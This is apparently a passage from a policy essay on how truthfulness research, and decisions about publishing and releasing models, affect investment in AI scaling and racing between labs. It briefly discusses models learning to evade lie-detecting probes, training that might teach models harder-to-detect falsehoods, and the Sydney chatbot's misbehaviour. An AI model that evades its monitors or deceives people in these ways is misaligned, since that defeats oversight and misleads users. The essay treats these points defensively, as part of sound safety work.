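*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) disputes an assumption that arguments about speed often make, that researchers will eventually solve alignment and the only question is whether they will do so in time. People disagree about what AI should do, and they change their minds, partly because of AI itself. Even for a fixed goal, nobody can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation, and rare failures add up when a system is widely used. An assistant that only just met Hilton's target of 99.9% and made a billion unhedged claims a day would state a million negligent falsehoods daily.

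Großmann also argues that well-behaved systems can cause harm together, through competition and their effects on institutions. Making each model truthful would not prevent this, so a more truthful model may contribute less to safety than its test results suggest, which would make *B* smaller. Truthfulness research would still have some use, since Großmann regards alignment as an important way to control risk.

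The effect on *h* is less clear. If safety depends on laws and institutions that must keep adapting to AI, a research breakthrough cannot make up for lost time, which makes speed more harmful. But institutions also learn from the systems people use, so they would learn less from a delay before those systems appear than from the same delay afterwards. Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends once the lab has built its most capable system, perhaps because that system helps to align its successors. When Gan let the danger continue, the chance of catastrophe under the regulator's fixed division of computing power was 99%. If the danger continues, an extra year before the most capable system arrives is worth much less unless people also use it to prepare for the years that follow.

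## What to publish, when and to whom

Researchers who find a way to make models more truthful have to decide what to do with it, even though nobody knows how much harm faster scaling would do. Hilton asked them to be especially careful about publication but did not say what that meant. They can publish everything, leave out the details that make copying easy, wait, tell only a few laboratories, or tell nobody. AI laboratories have tried most of these options, though often to protect a product rather than to slow AI down.

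### Five options

| Option | Effect on investment in scaling | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Closes no channel | None for science or safety work |
| Publication without the training recipe or data | Slows rivals that want to copy the method, but investors still see the result | Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment |
| Delay | Postpones everything that depends on the paper | Other people's safety work waits just as long |
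| Sharing with selected laboratories | Keeps the result from investors and other rivals | Fewer critics, and more people who could leak it |
| Silence | Closes every channel until someone leaks or rediscovers the result | Nobody else can use, check or correct it |

Withholding the details needed to reproduce a result achieves less than it seems to. If WebGPT's team had published its results but kept its 21,500 comparisons between answers private, a rival would have had to pay for its own comparisons, but would have known that they were worth paying for. That knowledge is often more valuable than the withheld details.

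A delay of *d* months avoids at most *d* months of the spending that publication would have prompted. It also deprives outside researchers of *d* months' use of the result. Let *m* be the monthly spending on scaling that publication would prompt, *h* the average harm per dollar, as before, and *b* the monthly benefit to safety from outsiders' use of the result. Each month of delay does good only when *m* × *h* > *b*. If these quantities stay constant, a laboratory should wait until others are about to publish the same result when the inequality holds, and publish at once when it doesn't. A compromise such as a three-month embargo makes sense only if the laboratory expects the balance to change, for example because it needs the time to find out whether the method raises capabilities.

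The risk of sharing research with selected laboratories depends on which ones receive it. If it goes to three companies that together have most of the customers, nearly all of the industry's products can improve, and the extra revenue can pay for scaling even if nothing is published. A government institute or a university group has no product to improve, so sharing with one doesn't raise revenue in this way.

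Keeping a method secret also leaves some of the risk in place. A laboratory that sells a model trained with a secret method still gains customers and impresses investors, and the secrecy only stops its rivals from using the method to do the same.

### What laboratories have promised

OpenAI addressed publication in its Charter, a statement of principles that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The Charter doesn't specify how to treat a method such as RLHF, which is both safety research and a way to improve products. OpenAI later published InstructGPT's training procedure in detail.

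The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on the theory of alignment, went much further in November 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 update: our new research directions* that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit.

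Soares explained the risk by comparing alignment insights to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper bound for a result instead of a single number, which makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. If alignment insights are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, and concluded that MIRI might have to delay some releases for a very long time.

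He was writing about technical capability. Publishing even an insight like interval arithmetic may risk increasing investment in scaling, because customers pay for results they can trust.

MIRI had other reasons for the policy. Soares wrote that its researchers flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and that they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He also thought MIRI's unfinished ideas were of little use to outsiders. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with people elsewhere on the same problems. One commenter on *On MIRI's new research directions* found the policy sensible for research but very bad for outreach and for building the field. By 2024, MIRI was turning towards policy work and outreach, according to a comment on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*.

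Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision to withhold research would be useful partly because it would generate data about the consequences of doing so (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). Outsiders can't easily collect that data because they don't know what MIRI withheld.

The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, a company working on alignment, sets rules for information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. Each project is secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only certain groups about a private one. Any employee can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Private information can be made public only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outside researchers agree.

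Limiting a secret to a few people makes it more likely to be kept. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. Three organisations with 30 people each would have a 40% chance of keeping a shared secret, even if every person were 99% reliable.

Conjecture gave five examples of dangerous information. The first three are code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. The other two are the fact that Conjecture uses a publicly known technique and the fact that it is interested in one. Disclosing either fact draws attention to ideas that others might then pursue, even though it doesn't reveal how anything works. A company can affect investment in the same way by announcing its interest in a method.

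However, the policy applies only to capabilities, so it would not cover a way to make a model admit ignorance.

Anthropic drew its line in a similar place. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds:

- Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish this work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".
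- "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable. RLHF is one of Anthropic's examples.
- "Alignment science" tests whether models really are aligned and how well the training methods work. Interpretability belongs here.

Most truthfulness research is of the second kind. Anthropic stated no general policy against publishing it and acknowledged that it is often economically valuable. The company argued that this could be good, because other developers may invest more in safety if alignment research makes models worth more. The investment effect can fund both safety and scaling, since a developer that earns more from an honest model can spend the extra revenue on safety staff and on chips.

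### Google DeepMind, and the question of motive

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Another summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The reported aim was to keep a competitive advantage.

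The kind of research DeepMind withheld is better evidence of its motives than the embargo. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that, according to researchers, the company had withheld work showing Google's own models performing badly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Papers about a model's failures give investors little reason to spend more on scaling, so a lab worried about acceleration would want to publish them and withhold methods that work.

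Commercial secrecy can still slow AI down. The head of the startup Iris.ai complained that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation, which people worried about acceleration would see as a benefit. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* noted that companies were withholding research they might once have shared, which was slowing the spread of ideas. But a company acting for commercial reasons will also withhold safety methods that give it an advantage, and will publish capabilities work that helps with recruitment or publicity.

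One way to tell the motives apart is to check whether a laboratory also limits its own use of what it withholds. Anthropic gave some evidence of such restraint in 2023, when it wrote that it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. The delay cost Anthropic potential sales, whereas an embargo on a paper usually protects a laboratory's sales.

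A laboratory that withholds its work may also lose researchers. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reported figures from the research firm Zeki showing that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers suggested that stricter publication rules, introduced over the same period, might have made DeepMind less attractive. However, a quarter of those who left went to Anthropic, which had the highest ratio of the companies in the report, at 22 to 1 in 2025. Anthropic also generally keeps capabilities work private, so a restrictive policy does not by itself drive people away. Researchers may mind restrictions less when they believe in the reason for them, or those who left DeepMind may have done so for better pay or prospects.

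Safety concerns play little part in what OpenAI now promises about publication. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and does not mention publishing research. Across the industry, companies disclose some information in detail and summarise the rest. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index that gave companies an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency about their models. It also notes that Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and giving outside reviewers a fuller version. But when Anthropic released information on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it redacted key parts of the risk report, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results.

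### Four ways alignment work can backfire

Publication is one of several points at which alignment work can go wrong. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, advised governments, foundations and other funders on four problems:

- In the relative progress problem, alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards. Useful models bring in revenue for the next training run, and researchers may relabel capabilities work to get safety grants. Guest and colleagues advised funders to make applicants explain how a project reduces risk, and to have experts attack the explanation.
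- A false sense of security arises when a system looks safer than it is, or when a method works on present systems but will fail on stronger ones. The remedies include outside audits, a clear statement of whether a method should keep working as models improve, and the ability to withdraw a model after release.
- In the dangerous valley problem, a system becomes safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. A licensing system could let regulators block such releases.
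- The bad principal problem arises when whoever controls an AI system wants to misuse it, since a better-aligned system is then a better tool. Governments could limit such actors' access to computing power, and developers could protect their models' weights from theft.

An example with invented figures shows how the valley works. Releasing a system would earn its developer $2 billion and benefit society, including the developer, by $4 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion and society $100 billion. The developer expects to gain from release if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society does so only if it is below 4%. A method that lowers the chance from 30% to 10% therefore leads the developer to release the system, at an expected cost to society of $10 billion for a benefit of $4 billion. A method that lowered the chance to 2% would give society an expected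 net gain of $2 billion.

Publishing a partial fix can be worse than publishing none if it lets many companies sell a dangerous product at once. But it can also help someone else find the rest of the fix.

Guest and colleagues thought Microsoft's troubles with its Sydney chatbot may have been good for the world. Existing methods such as RLHF could apparently have made the chatbot behave better, but people would have learned less about alignment problems if it had, and the same methods might not work on stronger systems. The argument is uncomfortable for anyone who develops such methods, but it depends on Sydney having done little harm, so it gives no general reason to leave faults in place.

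Guest and colleagues suggested that when a finding helps both safety and capabilities, researchers consider sharing it only with people who build safeguards. They noted that the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had said they intended to help with such exchanges. They warned that restricted sharing goes against scientific norms and makes results harder to check and build on, so it will often be the wrong choice. They also doubted that accidental insights from alignment research speed up capabilities much, because so many people already work on capabilities directly.

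Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took a similar position on interpretability research in 2023. They recommended deciding case by case how to publish. They would first share work that has high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely.

Guest and colleagues listed honesty among the subjects that may reduce risk more than they increase usefulness, but made an exception for work that mainly helps models answer everyday questions accurately. Companies already have a strong reason to pay for such work, so a foundation that funds it may only replace their money and thus add little to either investment or safety.

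### A disclosure ladder

If researchers may withhold results, somebody has to decide which ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical method that reduces false claims.

| Level | What researchers release | For a method that reduces false claims |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and results | Everything another team needs to repeat the work |
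| L1, public with redactions | The same, without details that would raise capabilities, and with the reasons logged | Test questions and results, without the training recipe |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions | The recipe, to auditors who try to make the model lie |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the work and the reason for the delay, with the material to follow | A notice now and the recipe in some months |

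The purpose is to publish evidence without revealing how to build the capability. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial plans and side effects but keep their manufacturing methods secret.

At least three people decide on each restriction: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the project and an outside expert on the subject. They write down who could misuse the material, how they could do it, and how likely and how large the harm is. They also record whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the harm, which level they have chosen, and when they will reconsider. They then sign a public log entry. Anyone can appeal, and at least half of the people who hear the appeal must be new to the case.

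This procedure would make it harder for a company to pass off a trade secret as a safety measure. The company could still keep information confidential for commercial reasons, but it would have to state those reasons, and named people would have to take responsibility for them. The date for reconsidering the restriction matters most, because restrictions without one tend to remain after the reason for them has gone.

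The procedure is less suited to the investment effect. The committee has to consider misuse, but a truthful customer-service chatbot may attract billions of dollars without anyone misusing it. A laboratory would have to ask the committee to consider how much a release might increase spending on scaling as well. Rivals and investors could also learn what is possible from the public log, if an entry announced a delayed method for halving false claims. Conjecture treated even its interest in a published technique as dangerous information. A vaguer entry, such as "a training method, withheld until March", would reveal less, but the public would then have less to challenge.

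### Reporting side effects and avoiding hype

Researchers can include in any publication the before-and-after capability tests that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for, with Ren and colleagues' correlations as context. This takes little extra work when a laboratory already runs the standard benchmarks. Funders can then distinguish a gain in honesty from a gain in knowledge, though the results can also draw attention to the gain in knowledge. Researchers should also report how often the model gives wrong answers and how often it declines to answer.

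Describing results without exaggeration also helps. "Wrong answers fell from 20% to 10% on 3,000 short factual questions, and the model declined twice as many" gives readers far less reason to expect a revolution than "we have solved hallucination", and is more useful to other researchers. Adding that nobody has tested the method on models that act over many steps would follow Guest and colleagues' advice and reduce false reassurance.

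Restraint of this kind mainly affects demonstration and reassurance. Like Cotra's plan to create less hype, it does little to prevent adoption.

### The case for openness

A safety method helps only the models that use it. Suppose one company handles a quarter of all conversations with AI and has a way to halve its models' false claims. If every company's models start with the same rate of false claims, the total would fall by 12.5% if only that company used the method and by 50% if every company did. The companies that most need such a method may also be the least likely to develop it themselves.

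Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that in most of machine learning, more important claims call for more disclosure, but that the most important claims about AI safety are often the hardest to check. They call this an evidential inversion. For example, if a company announced that RLHF reduced its model's toxic outputs by 80%, outsiders would need the training settings, the reward model, the tests and the original model to check the claim. Developers almost never release the reward model or the tests. Outsiders would need the same evidence to check a claim that training made a model honest.

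There is little evidence on how often outsiders check claims, but it is discouraging. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers for independent verification of their central claims and found none. The sample is so small that the true share with independent verification could be as high as about 28%, and only one person classified the papers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require more from papers that claim a powerful model is safe enough. Authors would list each such claim and the material needed to check it. They would publish the material if that is safe; otherwise, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it. If neither is possible, the authors could still mention the claim but could not use it to argue that a model is ready for release.

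This rule discourages secrecy without forbidding it. A company may keep its honesty training private, but then it can't cite the results as proof that its model is honest. That would reduce the reassurance channel, since evidence that nobody outside the company has seen would give people less reason to relax. It would leave the adoption channel open, because customers can buy a product without a conference's approval.

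Openness also brings people into the field, since students cannot learn from unpublished work. Without it, a small group may spend a year repeating an experiment that another group has already found useless. Reports of failed methods should be among the easiest to decide to publish, because they prevent this waste and rarely attract investors.

### How long withholding lasts

Withholding an improvement delays others only until they no longer need it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. That gap is a rough guide to how soon a withheld improvement stops mattering.

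The estimate compares whole models, so it may be wrong for any particular method. Other developers could match a model's overall performance without finding one of the methods behind it. They could also copy a simple method within weeks, once a product shows that it works. A result that few people are looking for, such as a test for a rare form of deception, might stay secret for years.

Leaks and rediscovery both shorten the wait. If rediscovery takes six months on average and a leak takes 12, and each is equally likely in any month, the secret lasts on average

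1 / (1/6 + 1/12) = 4 months.

Eliminating the risk of a leak would extend this only to six months, so tighter internal security gains little time when many teams are working on the same problem.

Under the four-month guide, about the last two months of a six-month embargo such as DeepMind's have no effect on acceleration, because rivals already have something similar. Those months mainly keep the evidence from people who would check it. MIRI's very long delays make sense only for ideas that nobody else is close to having.

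### Three findings

A laboratory could decide with four questions:

1. If we publish, how much extra money will go into scaling, and through which channel?
2. How soon will others have the same result anyway?
3. Who needs the result for safety, and do they need the evidence, the method or both?
4. What is the least restrictive option that avoids most of the harm, and when will we review it?

A laboratory that develops a new calibration test should publish it, because the test improves safety most if everyone uses it and results from different laboratories are comparable. Publication might help buyers find reliable models and so raise some developers' revenue, but companies such as Artificial Analysis already publish comparisons that penalise wrong answers. The laboratory should withhold only a set of questions, which independent evaluators can hold. This keeps the questions out of training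 data so that the test stays valid, and is unrelated to investment.

The second finding is a cheap training recipe that halves a model's false claims. This is the hardest of the three cases, since any developer could use the recipe within weeks and customers would notice the improvement. Suppose publication would bring in $200 million of extra AI spending a month and others would find the recipe in four months. Withholding it would then avoid at most $800 million of spending. AI spending in 2026 is about 400 times as large as safety grants, so by Cotra's proportional standard, $800 million of AI spending weighs as much as $2 million of safety work. If the money went entirely to developers close to general AI, and a dollar there did ten times the average harm, the $800 million would weigh as much as $20 million of safety work.

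The laboratory can compare these figures with what outsiders would lose by waiting. If 40 safety researchers who each cost $25,000 a month would be half as productive without the recipe, a four-month wait would cost $2 million. Publishing now and waiting would then be equally good on the first figure, but on the second the laboratory should wait. Neither calculation includes the harm from false claims that other companies' models would make during the wait, which could easily make publishing the better choice.

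The answer also depends on whether the laboratory is about to sell a model trained with the recipe. If it is, investors will see the improvement anyway, and secrecy mostly protects the laboratory's lead over rivals. It should then publish, or at least publish the tests and give the recipe to other developers' safety teams. If it has no such plans, it could wait up to four months while outside auditors check that the model really makes fewer false claims, since the recipe might only have taught it to make false claims that are harder to catch.

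The third is a probe that reads a model's activations to detect lying. Customers might pay for it, but it needs access to the model's internals and is harder to turn into a product than the recipe. Its value for safety depends on other people trying to fool it, because an undetected weakness would produce the false reassurance that Guest and colleagues feared. That is a strong reason to publish the method, the test cases and the failures.

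The laboratory should still keep private the probes it uses to monitor its own models, and leave them out of training so that the models do not learn to evade them. Outside auditors could test these probes under controlled access, which is level L2 on Navaie's ladder. When the laboratory replaces a probe, it should reconsider whether to publish the old one, since a probe that is no longer in use may be safe to release and useful for others to attack.

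## When and how to release a more truthful model

Release may affect investment in scaling more than publication does. Investors who don't read papers can still try a product. A successful product also brings in money for chips and takes customers from rivals. The investment boom followed ChatGPT's launch, not the publication of InstructGPT's training method earlier that year.

Rivals can also learn from a product by collecting its answers and training their own models on them, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Following therefore saves them about seven months, though some of that comes from blog posts, gossip between researchers and theft rather than released products.

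### Five ways to release a model

A developer can choose how many people use a new model and what they can do with it. Nobody has released the same model in several ways to compare the results, so the last column of the table is based on judgement.

| Kind of release | Who can see what the model does | Likely effect on investment in scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and any investors the company invites | Small, though the model may speed up the company's own research |
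| Limited testers | Chosen auditors or customers | Small with auditors, larger with big companies that pay |
| Developer access | People who build software with it | Moderate, since it brings in revenue but few other people see the model |
| Free public chatbot | Everyone | Probably the largest, as with ChatGPT |
| Open weights | Everyone, including rivals who want to modify it | Unclear, since prices fall but use spreads |

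Internal use avoids public attention but can still bring more powerful AI closer. A research assistant that truthfully reports which experiments failed saves time, so a truthful model could speed up work on its successor even if it earned no revenue. Anthropic has begun to limit such use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

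### What past restrictions were for

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages. The largest came 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). The restriction did not deter Microsoft, which announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, while the company was still holding back the largest version. A staged release may even advertise a model, since investors can infer that the developer considers it powerful.

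Anthropic held back the first Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, for a different reason. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities and began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. This is the clearest case of a company delaying a release to avoid speeding up the race. Claude came out in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT.

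If Anthropic had launched a chatbot in July 2022, the boom might have begun almost five months earlier. But few people had heard of Anthropic, so a launch might have attracted much less attention than ChatGPT's. Anthropic's delay also stopped having much effect once OpenAI released ChatGPT. At best, Anthropic postponed the boom by a few months, and nobody can tell whether it did.

In 2026, both companies restricted models mainly to limit misuse. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and limited access to it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Gan reports that Anthropic, in the registration statement for its stock market listing, says it has delayed releases and limited early access so that safety measures keep pace with capabilities.

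OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses requests for advanced help with hacking, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities in this area.

Spending kept growing during these restrictions. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and four times as much, $5.56 billion, in the same quarter a year later. Amodei says the company was holding back Mythos for much of the later quarter. The expense might have grown faster without the delay, but there is no sign that the delay reduced it.

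Restrictions on misuse don't stop most customers from buying a model. A bank can use Astra to check contracts even if the model refuses to help anyone break into a network. Such restrictions would therefore do little to limit how much a more truthful model increases investment, since it appeals to ordinary customers mainly by giving them fewer wrong answers.

### Waiting alone

A company that delays a release to avoid speeding up scaling may lose a lot and achieve little. Suppose two equal firms have each developed a more truthful model and must decide whether to release it now or in six months. If both wait, each earns $4 billion from its old model over those six months. If both release, the market grows and each earns $5 billion. If only one releases, it earns $7 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Each firm spends half its revenue on scaling. Each also expects to lose $2 billion for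 every $1 billion of scaling above the level reached if both wait, because faster scaling makes a disaster more likely. The table shows each firm's earnings minus this loss.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | A: $4 billion, B: $4 billion (total scaling $4 billion) | A: $1 billion, B: $6 billion (total scaling $4.5 billion) |
| Firm A releases | A: $6 billion, B: $1 billion (total scaling $4.5 billion) | A: $3 billion, B: $3 billion (total scaling $5 billion) |

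Each firm gets $2 billion more by releasing, whatever the other does. So both release and get $3 billion each, although each would get $4 billion if both waited. If only A waits, its spending on scaling falls from $2.5 billion to $1 billion, but B's rises from $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. Total spending on scaling falls by 10%, and A loses two thirds of its payoff.

A penalty of more than $2 billion for early release would make waiting the better choice for both firms. Waiting could also be the better choice if the firms face the same decision every six months and each will wait only as long as the other does. Releasing early would then gain a firm $2 billion once and cost it $1 billion in every later period. The firm should wait if a dollar six months from now is worth more than about 67 cents to it today.

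In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the example, this is like A refusing to promise that it will wait no matter what B does.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how strongly competition could push companies to hurry. Three labs, each facing the catastrophe risk in Gan's other model, choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Under a common rule that binds all three, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces cumulative risk by at least the monthly discount rate *r*, which is 0.25%. A lab that chooses alone needs a reduction of at least

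*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds of leading the market, and π is the market leader's prize as a share of the industry's total value. The first term is *N* times *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%. The lab therefore needs a reduction of about 8.3% for each month of delay, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

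If the labs race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, the same as at full speed in Gan's other model. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. Gan chose κ to reproduce an assumed speed of racing, so the numbers illustrate the incentive but don't measure it. Like the other model, this one leaves out how many chips the labs buy.

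Competitors can sometimes restrain each other without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time while safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of racing speed. When the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If that risk is a constant λ a year, both firms do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing when

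λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

where α is how fast a firm's profit grows when it races and β is how fast its rival's racing reduces that profit. If racing together makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half the racing speed, the risk must be at least 5% a year. This condition is not enough by itself, because each firm must also have no reason to break away. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only one of these two patterns that can last when risk is low. At intermediate risk either can last, and at high risk only pacing can.

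They also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This complicates the case for keeping a truthful model inside the company. Secrecy keeps the model from exciting investors, but it also gives rivals reason to suspect that the company is further ahead than it appears. In the repeated version of the two-firm example, suppose a firm could break the truce for two periods before its rival found out, gaining $2 billion in each. The firm would then keep the truce only if a dollar in the next period were worth at least 82 cents to it now, instead of 67.

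### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't call for an immediate one.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies sometimes have their own reasons to delay a product, but in the two-firm example, each firm's own incentives lead it to release even though both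 would gain from waiting.

President Trump opposed any slowdown. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI, which makes a legal penalty for racing less likely. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. If it did, those companies might earn more and have more to spend on scaling, so a rule would have to limit speed as well as market entry.

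On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei disclosed the delay, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's formula for the odds of leading the market, arriving six weeks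 late would lower a company's chance against two equal rivals from 33% to 31%.

The delay affects training more than sales. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. It went public ten days later and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $2.6 billion on computing and infrastructure in six weeks, so this money could pay for far more scaling than the delay postpones. UA.News also reports that smaller research runs continue and Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to safety, security and related work.

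Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. But investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a serious loss. In October, the company's registration statement had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

Its rivals kept releasing models. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, mentions new versions of OpenAI's Astra and Sol and praise for Google's Gemini Neon in late November. He also reports that OpenAI proposed measuring the pace of progress by improvements in pretraining perplexity. UA.News reported that on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

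Amodei wants Congress to require more. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses principles for legislation that include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Tech Trenches reports that every leading lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A law like this could supply the penalty missing from the two-firm example, though it would limit research more than sales.

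Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a rule that bears more directly on investment. Independent auditors would check how each company uses its computing power, and the company would have to move much of it from capability research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capability research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. If computing power doubled every six months, the company would need about 12 and a half months to regain its original amount of computing power for that research, which is close to their estimate. The cap would weaken the link between revenue and more capable models, because companies would have to use most new chips for other work. Extra revenue would still pay for some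 capability research, because the cap is a percentage of a company's total computing power and would rise with it.

A common objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk argues that this depends on what companies delay. If they keep developing models but release them six months later, Chinese developers have less to copy and may fall behind by a similar amount. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside American companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that if the leading country halted development entirely, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. ChinaTalk also argues that revenue lost by American companies would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. If customers postpone purchases instead of switching, a company that waits alone loses less relative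 to its rivals than in the two-firm example.

### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone run it, so competition pushes prices down. Commey reports cost estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute for a long cybersecurity test in July 2026. At advertised prices, the test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. Low prices leave developers less revenue to spend on larger models, but they encourage customers to run models more, which is also a form of scaling.

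In Gan's model of racing labs, full openness removes the race because no lab could get ahead if every lab published its capability findings at once. All would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Open weights fall well short of this because they give rivals a finished model without the research behind it, and the developer can keep its next model private.

Commey examines whom a developer delays by keeping weights private. Commey assumes that people without access find a substitute at a constant rate of λ a year, so the chance that they still lack one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). With illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the chances after one year are 39% and 50%. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it adds more to the defenders' expected abilities than to the attackers'. Keeping the weights private can still be the better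 policy, because it also stops casual attackers, who would struggle to find a substitute.

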